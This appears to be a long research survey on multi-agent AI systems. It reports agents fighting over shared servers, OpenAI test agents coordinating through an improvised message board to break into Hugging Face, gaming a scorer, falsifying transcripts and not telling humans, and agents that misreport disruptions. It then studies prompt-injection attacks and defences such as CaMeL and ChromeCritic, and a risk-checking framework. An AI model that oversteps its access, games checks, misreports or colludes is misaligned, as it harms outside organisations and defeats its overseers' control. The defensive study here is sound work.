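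The situation is artificial, since few firms would give three agents administrator rights on one server and contradictory orders. But Anthropic had seen something similar in its own work, which probably inspired the test. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that agents working on maths problems sometimes accidentally started in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many killed the others' processes and used decoys and disguised names to protect their own. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter, triggered by certain words in their reasoning, was killing their processes.

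Agents can fight like this even when their instructions are compatible. The maths agents' tasks didn't conflict, but a shared workspace and an unexplained interruption were enough to start a fight. Separate folders would have prevented that incident, whereas clearer instructions would not have.

### Replies and related tests since August

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't come naturally with greater intelligence. Mythos Preview's readiness to lock out its peers supports this, but the overall results are less clear, since Mythos 5 was the strongest model in both trust tests and the most peaceful in the end. Its peacefulness could come from its capability or its training. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a short reply on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the report, suggests that deliberate training for cooperation is the more likely explanation.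 If that is right, the truces may not carry over to conflicts unlike those in training.

Security practitioners quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* mostly recommended separate identities, narrow permissions and good logs. Several of them sell products that provide these. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that an attacker would only have to change the shared environment so that an agent believes it is under attack, without hijacking any agent. He also said that the agents didn't report their actions to their operators. This doesn't match the many truces in which agents confessed in writing and asked for a person.

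No outside group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiments by November 2026, but independent studies of related behavior include other developers' models. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in 268 situations where a task needed something that an existing task was already using, such as disk space or a meeting room. The agents could disrupt the existing task but did not have permission to. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the existing one failed. In 31.9% of those cases, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how it had handled it. For example, one agent cancelled a team's regular meeting to free the room for a client and reported only that the room was booked.

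An instruction to leave existing tasks alone reduced this behavior but didn't end it. The existing tasks in ClashBench couldn't act against the agents, so agents can take hostile action without being provoked by a rival.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines what leads an agent to act against a peer in eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It finds that agents do so when they can see they are losing, regard the peer as the cause, and have an action available that would turn the peer's lead into their own. In one scenario, 43 of 44 violations came from an agent that was blocked at the time. The third condition is the easiest for a designer to remove, by not giving one agent control over another's work.

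A control group, such as three agents told to use the same language, would show how much of the fighting in Anthropic's conflict test came from the contradictory orders and how much from sharing a server. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) uses this method on publicly reported incidents, mostly with single agents. It rebuilds each incident and runs it alongside a copy that lacks only the supposed cause. Current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% without it.

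Two other projects have stronger safeguards against chance and error than Anthropic's report describes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies how agents learn from each other to game a task's scoring. The researchers fixed their sample sizes and predictions in advance and ran 16,129 agents on one OpenAI model, then repeated the key conditions on other models, including Opus 5.5. For *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from its written protocol.

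Developers' reports rarely cover how agents behave in groups. Anderson found almost no tests of groups in system cards, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. The system card for Mythos 5 also has a section on teams, but its tests measure how well the teams browse and program, not how the agents treat each other.

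## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, fought and colluded on machines set aside for experiments.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a shared place to leave messages and began working as a team.

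Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's reasoning and actions.

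### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known note for other agents, asking for a missing file |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service that they all use |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the activity, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
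| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents start leaving messages again |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posts them for the others |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face at about 04:40 UTC and run their own commands there from about 16:00 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
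| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The accounts agree closely on 11 July, but some other dates and counts differ. OpenAI puts the first new message at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR dates the main message board to about 23:00. Both times could be correct, because METR found that agents were already using a smaller board by 17:00. For 10 July, OpenAI counts 14 exposed credentials and METR mentions two.

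It is also unclear when the attack ended. In METR's data it was fading by 12 July, after a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously around 01:30, for reasons METR couldn't establish. But OpenAI's timeline shows agents still downloading source code on 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date, but it saw almost nothing from before 7 July.

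OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and got in touch again. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and was told that it had already done so.

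### The damage

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one server and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from the first worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of which they put in public places where other agents could fetch it. One 731 MB file came from a user's private account. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, internal network and staff messaging. One or more agents changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the live product.

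The agents also stored files using someone's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name, and they broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI later sent notices to more than 100 organisations, but a notice alone doesn't show that agents broke into the organisation that received it.

### A team that nobody designed

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started "tens of thousands" of agents in total, so if that means at least 20,000, the board's agents were at most 6% of them. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

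OpenAI had planned for no channels between these agents. The message board opened about 720,000 between its 1,200 members.

One agent also became an orchestrator without anyone appointing it. The agent that founded the main board was running out of budget and passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents took over coordinating the Hugging Face attack.

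The agents made up rules as they worked. They could put a "hold" on an action or veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

### What the agents wanted

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a flag, a secret string that proves its attack worked. In some tasks, contrary to the test makers' intent, an agent can't get the flag by exploiting the prescribed flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

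Within hours, the agents had a method for producing the flag for any task. They didn't rely on it, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check. METR found that OpenAI hadn't implemented it, so the agents could have received full marks immediately with the method they already had.

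METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
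| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and around 30% by solutions or records. METR therefore concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. OpenAI instead describes agents that were trying to find the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July, after Hugging Face published its own account.

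METR's version is based on more evidence about the agents' reasoning, but its researchers didn't have time to check the labels. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

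### Peers as a reason to continue

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR's searches found no agent that concluded the attack was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn what happened when an agent submitted its work or lost the program it was attacking. Only an agent willing to ruin its own run could find out. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to do it. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, was told to go ahead, and decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

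The agents occasionally stopped one another. One asked the others for permission to email a researcher through a stolen account, and another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent complied. The agent that objected had the same handle as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in, so it apparently considered breaking into a company acceptable but not deceiving a person.

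A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but no agent told a human. METR found between three and six that considered doing so, and they dropped the idea because reporting wasn't their task or they saw no way to do it. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, which left the decision with the agents involved.

Agents also falsified entries in at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7%. All the cases METR found were small tests intended to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw little sign of agents trying to hide from people.

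### Did training make them defer?

OpenAI trains its leading models to start sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. When it reviewed earlier training runs, it found agents communicating through improvised channels even when the tool was off. OpenAI believes the agents generalised from the official tool, because they had earned rewards for using it to work with others. During one training run of the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data, increased sharply.

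Anderson attributes to OpenAI the stronger view that training as sub-agents played an important part in making the agents defer to others. OpenAI's technical report supports the claim about collaboration but doesn't mention deference. An agent can collaborate and still pursue its own task, but if it defers, it may abandon that task when another agent asks. The sacrifices suggest that the agents did defer. It is still unclear whether sub-agent training caused this, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training.

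Tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. In early August the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attempted attack. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anderson, instances of the model also coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. He also thinks Anthropic probably trains sub-agents in a similar way, so we can't determine from the tests whether that training is to blame.

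### Why safe members don't guarantee a safe team

Anderson argues more broadly that safety often doesn't compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. In the office team, for example, suppose browser agent 1 can buy on credit, the payment agent holds the card, and each obeys a rule never to spend more than €4,000. If both place the order, the firm can spend €8,000 without either agent breaking its rule.

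*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues (2025) described this danger before the incident. It divides failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible goals get in each other's way), conflict (agents have different goals), and collusion (agents cooperate against the interests of the people they affect). Anderson quotes its warning that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

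Anderson's clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude split the work into pieces that each looked harmless and give them to separate sub-agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign as a whole. He also cites a proof-of-concept by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that read each agent's record separately miss this kind of attack. In work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, which he cites too, agents that individually accept human correction resist it as a group.

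A team of agents can gain access to an account that no member could open at the start, because an agent that finds credentials can send them to the others. In July, one agent found working credentials and posted them, and every agent on the board could then use them. A review of what each agent could access at the start would have missed this.

Anderson also expects groups to adopt more ambitious goals over time, because an agent with a big goal has the most reason to recruit others. He calls the evidence from this incident mixed. The agents' goal hardly changed from getting a passing score, but their methods escalated. In the first hours, most messages were about solving the tasks properly. By 10 July, most were about deceiving the scorer, and on the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% were about the attack on Hugging Face.

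### Were the agents already misbehaving alone?

The Hugging Face incident is a weaker example than the spying campaign of safe agents forming an unsafe group, because the agents may not have been safe to begin with. On this reading, each agent was already cheating, and the group only supplied the means.

OpenAI reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700)). The agents on the board were therefore mostly those with the strongest reason to cheat. Anderson accepts that they were probably already misbehaving to some extent when they found the board.

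Individual agents had also trespassed before. On 13 May, one used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file it needed, apparently without help. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds behavior had increased during training. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

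But this reading doesn't explain the sacrifices. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to ruin its run so that strangers can learn something. Some of these agents believed they had already lost their chance, which makes the choice easier, but others still had something to lose. METR also saw agents work on problems that weren't theirs and noticed no free-riding.

The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The agents that joined may have followed their peers, or each may have decided separately that the attack had become worth trying. Anthropic's experiments showed that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice even without persuasion.

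Working as a group clearly let the agents do more, and it probably made at least some of them more willing to attack outsiders. To measure the effect on willingness, someone would have to run the same tasks with and without the message board and count the agents that attack outsiders. METR couldn't do this with the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but results from it might not apply to a model trained to be unusually persistent.

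### What was special about the test

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it removed several protections. It switched off the filters that block dangerous security work, left out the instructions agents get in its products, and didn't use the second model that reviews risky actions. According to Anderson, the models also had "reduced cyber refusals" and OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring. But some monitoring was still running, since it produced the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI's checks on agents' reasoning had mainly covered internal coding work rather than research tests like this one.

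OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Many agents had budgets that let them work for days, and agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

These conditions make a repeat in an ordinary product less likely. In OpenAI's early tests, its product instructions and the software around the model reduced the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

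A hundredfold reduction also means different things for a small team and a large fleet. Suppose that 1% of unprotected agents would attack an outsider and that the safeguards cut this to 0.01%. In a team of five, the chance that at least one does so is 0.05%. Among 20,000 agents that decide independently, it is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86,

or 86%. If agents can share what they find, one may be enough.

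Some of the causes are also ordinary. An agent working on a task about a protein database wrote the first note to other agents. A few days earlier, an agent had tried to get around its restrictions because its spreadsheet task depended on links it couldn't open. Neither task involved hacking. An office team will also meet impossible tasks, such as ordering a printer that no supplier has in stock, and its members can leave each other messages in their shared folder.

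Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An internal team had seen an agent use the first message board in May, and the staff who responded to the alert on 27 June also identified the board. The people in charge of incident response didn't know about it or grasp its significance when they dealt with the outage in July. Anderson's statement that the company erased the board without detecting it is therefore too simple.

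OpenAI says that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

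## Designs that keep web content from directing the team

A model may ignore a vaccine or a warning, and people may not act on an alert like the one OpenAI's staff received on 27 June. Some researchers therefore assume that a page will eventually fool an agent, and they design the system to limit what a fooled agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this approach, noting that computer security has long had to build dependable systems from parts that fail.

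### CaMeL writes the plan before it opens a page

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent between two language models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that contains every tool call the agent may make. It never receives the contents of web pages, emails or files. The reading model processes that material and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planning model's program.

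Suppose the buyer asks such an agent to look up a chair on a supplier's site and email the price to a colleague. The plan opens the page, has the reading model extract the price, and sends one email. If the page contains an instruction to email the firm's price list to a stranger, the reading model may well be misled, but it can only return a wrong price, and nothing on the page can add a second email to the plan.

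The page could still corrupt what goes into that email. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Data derived from a value keeps these labels, so a summary of a private file stays private. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. The labels are the kind of record that Hardy's compiler lacked, since it did not track whose authority lay behind a file name.

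According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. In later tests on teams, it reduced task performance more.

### Protecting each member does not protect the team

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of all job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither that agent's planning model nor the orchestrator's saw the records, so both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treats the orchestrator's requests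 as coming from its user, so it planned both a message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the gap exists in every team that has an orchestrator, sub-agents, and a tool that returns untrusted content.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction and data. The sending agent passes the instruction as a message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The agent sends data such as prices, names and summaries separately, as values that the receiving agent's plan can use but its planning model can't read. In the office team, the payment agent would receive an instruction to pay the enclosed amount to the enclosed supplier, and the model that plans the payment couldn't read anything a supplier wrote.

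The researchers tested this on AgentDojo tasks that they had divided among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and design.

| Model | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

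The last two columns differ by about nine attacks in 4,745, so the benchmark rarely tests the gap that multi-CaMeL closes. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, which suggests that the attacks are easy for a recent model to resist. The proof and the applicant example are therefore better reasons to split the handoff than the table. Unlike better training, which helps a model resist the attacks its developers thought of, the split also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

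Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how these designs affect success rates on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the plan was finished before any agent had seen the data. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find what the plan asked for and returned something similar, such as readings from other dates, and the remaining steps used that data. An office team could buy the wrong printer this way even without an attacker.

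The guarantee also covers only teams in which every request runs from an orchestrator down to a sub-agent. The researchers leave peer messages and shared memory to future work, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the office team's shared folder. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning memory between agents may be more durable than filtering prompts. For the office team, that would mean a folder the document agent can write to and the payment agent can't read.

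### When the agent clicks instead of calling a tool

AgentDojo's tools have fixed meanings, so a planning model knows what sending an email will do. The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, and a planning model that can't see the screen has to guess. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for every situation it could foresee. A plan might check whether a cookie notice covers the page. The reading model describes the screen, a second isolated call compares the description with the expected condition, and the interpreter picks the branch.

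These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the paper reports that the design kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The protected agent solved 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. Repeated attempts are harmless when the task is to change a font, but an agent buying chairs for a firm could place the same order five times.

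An attacker who can't add steps to an agent's plan can still influence which of the existing steps it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their plans routinely include a step for dismissing cookie notices. They placed an imitation notice inside an advertisement, the reading model misidentified it as real, and the agent clicked through to a site the attacker had chosen. Checking against the page's underlying code caught some of these advertisements. The strictest check, in which other models reviewed the reading model's answer, still missed advertisements with specially altered pixels.

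### Fixing in advance who may call whom

Jha and colleagues at Cornell Tech showed that having another model judge whether each call serves the user's goal doesn't reliably stop control-flow hijacking. In the same paper, they propose a defence named ControlValve. Before the team starts, ControlValve sets rules for which agents may call which others, in what order and under what conditions. It then blocks any call that breaks these rules.

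The idea comes from ordinary software, where control-flow integrity restricts a running program to paths approved in advance. In the earlier hijacked purchase example, a permitted sequence would have required browser agent 2 to run next, so the planner's call to the document agent would have failed even though the planner treated the false report as true.

The planner in this design still reads what the browser agents write, which CaMeL forbids. The planner can therefore react when a product is sold out, but a page can also influence any choice the sequence doesn't fix.

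Rules like these have to be enforced outside the orchestrating model. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that a model follows a rule in its prompt only with some probability, and that additional rules compete for its attention. Code can refuse a call that breaks the rule every time. But *StateGate* (2026) notes that frameworks that enforce only the order of steps accept an agent's report that a step is complete without checking it. If browser agent 2 falsely reports that it has confirmed the price, the framework allows the next call. The condition for moving on should therefore be something that code can check, such as whether two recorded prices agree.

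In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing (2026) tested a policy gate outside the model for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, the gate approves or refuses it, and a separate executor carries out approved actions. An auditor is independent of all three. Each approval works once, and only for the exact command the gate checked. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If a legitimate task needs five approvals and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 44% (1 − 0.889^5). A firm would have to reduce these refusals before its staff would accept the gate.

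### What Google built into Chrome

Google faced the same problem in Chrome, which has to work on any website. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a compromise in which the model that plans the next action reads web pages. Google accepts that a page may hijack this model and limits the consequences with several layers of protection around it.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action before the browser performs it. The critic sees a description of the action but none of the page's raw content, so text on the page can't reach it directly. This makes it harder to fool than a checker that reads the same text as the planner. But if the user asked for a chair, the critic may still approve buying one from the wrong supplier, because the purchase matches the request.

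Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that never sees web content sorts sites into those the agent may only read and those it may also click and type on. An advertisement embedded from an unrelated site should never reach the model. The agent can send data only to sites in the second group, which protects the firm's bank account while the agent shops for chairs. This does little when two suppliers both belong to the task. If the agent may read the firm's prices at supplier B and type on supplier A's site, the limits allow it to enter those prices on supplier A's site, and only the critic could stop it.

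The first version used only one part of this design, the list of sites the agent may both read and act on. That may explain why Chrome's agent read a page embedded from another domain when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it some weeks later. Another possible explanation is that the gate classified that page as relevant to their question.

The last layer is user confirmation. Chrome asks the user before it visits banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a stored password. The promise is weaker for purchases and messages, where Parker says the agent "will try to" pause first. He gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. Google does offer up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a serious breach.

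### Handoffs without free text

Chrome's planner reads pages because it has to react to them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an agent to react to untrusted text without reading it. A second, quarantined agent reads the text and passes on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance, none of which can hold an instruction.

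Their shopping agent, for example, never sees customer reviews. The quarantined agent scores each review on how strongly it supports the product and on its relevance, and the shopping agent uses the median scores. The researchers tried the method on three jobs.

| Job and model | Success without the defence | Success with it | Attacks that worked without it | Attacks that worked with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
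| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling by email, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Removing free text did not reduce success on shopping and scheduling tasks, because ratings and time slots fit into fields. It did eliminate a third of the successful software repairs, because bug reports explain in words what went wrong.

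The shopping test makes the method look better than it would on some other sites, because only the reviews went through the quarantined agent. The shopping agent still read the rest of the product page. This setup is reasonable on a large marketplace where strangers write the reviews. On a dishonest supplier's own website, the product description is just as suspect, so the office team would have to turn the whole page into fields for price, stock and delivery time.

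Restricting answers to a fixed format also doesn't ensure that they are true. *APPA* (2026) has disposable child agents read untrusted content and return answers in a fixed format, but acknowledges that a malicious child can still pick an allowed value that is false.

### Fewer permissions and separate sessions

The harm a false value or a hijacked reader can do depends on what else the agent can reach. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents by default can access all their tools and data at any time. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a separate short-lived agent for each task, with a filter that passes on only the data the task needs and asks the user before releasing more.

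For browser agents, the login is usually the permission that matters most. Each browser session keeps its own cookies, so the firm can give browser agent 1 separate sessions for suppliers A and B. The agent then isn't logged in to B when it reads a malicious page at A. The separation fails if the agent still has B's prices in its context, so the harness should also start a fresh agent with an empty context for each supplier. The planner can compare the prices as numbers afterwards.

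This is somewhat less convenient and takes a little more computing time, but it requires no new research. Agents that share one browser profile lose the benefit, even if their prompts describe them as separate specialists.

### The office team opens a malicious page

Suppose a dishonest supplier plants a notice on its page saying that a deposit is due at once to an unfamiliar account. The page also contains planted text that makes the agent reading it record a price of €150 for a chair that costs €210 at checkout. An honest competitor charges €190.

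Without protection, browser agent 1 reports the deposit as an open step, and the planner may send the payment agent to pay it. The supplier also wins the order, because the false price makes twelve chairs appear to cost €1,800, less than the competitor's €2,280.

| Measure | The demand for a deposit | The false price |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before any page opens | Fails, since no step pays a deposit | Still wins the order |
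| Handoff limited to price, stock and delivery | Has no field to travel in | Fits the price field |
| Separate sessions, no stored logins | Can't spend the firm's credit elsewhere | No effect |
| Buyer confirms the payment | Looks odd, so the buyer may well stop it | Looks like a bargain |
| Code compares the checkout total with the recorded price | No effect | Stops the payment |

Under the fixed plan, the page can no longer call the payment agent at will, which was the most dangerous part of the attack, but it can still show a false price. The chairs cost €2,520 at checkout, €240 more than the competitor's. Adding a €900 printer brings the total to €3,420, which is under the card's €4,000 limit, so a spending cap would not catch the fraud. Enforcing the permitted sequence would not catch it either, because every agent acts in the right order.

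The comparison in the last row takes one line of code and catches this version, but it can't catch a supplier that charges exactly €150 and never delivers. Human buyers guard against this by using a list of approved suppliers or paying after delivery, and the team can do the same.

### Do web tasks need plans that change?

The main objection to fixed plans is that an agent cannot plan a search before knowing what it will find. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes plan-first designs as less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent inspects the result of each step and revises its strategy. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) finds plan-first designs most effective on uniform, rule-bound sites, such as standard online shops, and recommends step-by-step decisions for changeable sites, such as cloud management consoles.

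Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) reply in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that most web tasks need less improvisation than people think. They reviewed all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. By their count, a fixed program could complete 699 of them (81%) without any model reading the pages. The other 161 needed a quarantined model to interpret some text, but none required a new plan partway through.

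That result is an upper bound. The researchers classified the tasks by hand and ran no agent on them. They also assumed that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of commands, so that a program can request a product search instead of clicking through pages. Few sites do, and the existing commands of WebArena's forum cover only 33% of its 129 tasks. Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and checkable answers, and they leave out requests like "read my emails and complete all the action items", which Piet and colleagues concede can't have a fixed plan.

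Fixed programs can also fail because of small mistakes in the input. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would correct the spelling.

A more modest position is to require a fixed plan only for steps with serious consequences. When a program fails, Piet and colleagues would have it stop and report the error, or write a new plan from trusted information such as an error code and the user's clarification. It could also switch to free browsing, but only with the user's consent and reduced permissions, such as read-only access. Because browser agent 2 has no logins, the office firm could let it explore the web freely and have the buyer choose from the suppliers it finds. A fixed procedure would then handle the order and payment.

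This reply is convincing for purchases, because the few steps that move money are easy to identify. It is less convincing where harm comes from steps that look minor. A search on a supplier's site can reveal to the supplier what the firm pays elsewhere, and the AI Village's agents caused harm by sending ordinary emails. Restricting an exploring agent to reading is therefore safe only if the agent also holds no secrets.

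Research teams are the hardest to protect, because a sub-agent that surveys a field has to return prose, and the lead agent has to read it before deciding what to look up next. Neither a fixed plan nor a list of permitted values suits that work. The designer can still decide in advance what the team may do with the finished text, for instance that it may only go to the user.

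## Checking a team before and after deployment: the Australian framework and other guidance

A firm that deploys a team of agents has to check that its safeguards work, and check again when the team or its surroundings change. For example, a rule that a research team may send text only to the user gives no protection if the harness doesn't enforce it, or if someone later gives a sub-agent an email account.

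In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues set out a method for checking a team of agents before and after deployment. The report was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. For each way a team can fail, it lists measures that might help and who can take them. It leaves the choice of measures to the deployer, because a failure rate that a firm accepts for scheduling meetings may be far too high for payments.

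### From risk factor to consequence

The method traces harm from risk factor to failure mode to consequence. A risk factor is a condition that makes failure more likely, a failure mode is a specific way the team goes wrong, and a consequence is the harm that results if nobody contains the failure. In the office team, the members pass each other free text, which is a risk factor. The planner may therefore treat a supplier's demand for a deposit as an approved payment (the failure), and the firm loses the money (the consequence). A firm can have a risk factor for years without any failure.

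Controls act at different points along the chain:

- Prevention controls act before the failure. If reports to the planner have fields only for price, stock and delivery, the demand for a deposit can't reach it.
- Recovery controls detect a failure that has begun or limit the harm. A bank that holds each payment for a day gives the buyer time to cancel.
- Foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, provide what the other controls depend on. The buyer can't cancel the right payment without a record that links it to an order.
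- Assurance activities check whether the other controls work. A tester might send the planner a false demand for a deposit and see whether any money leaves the account.

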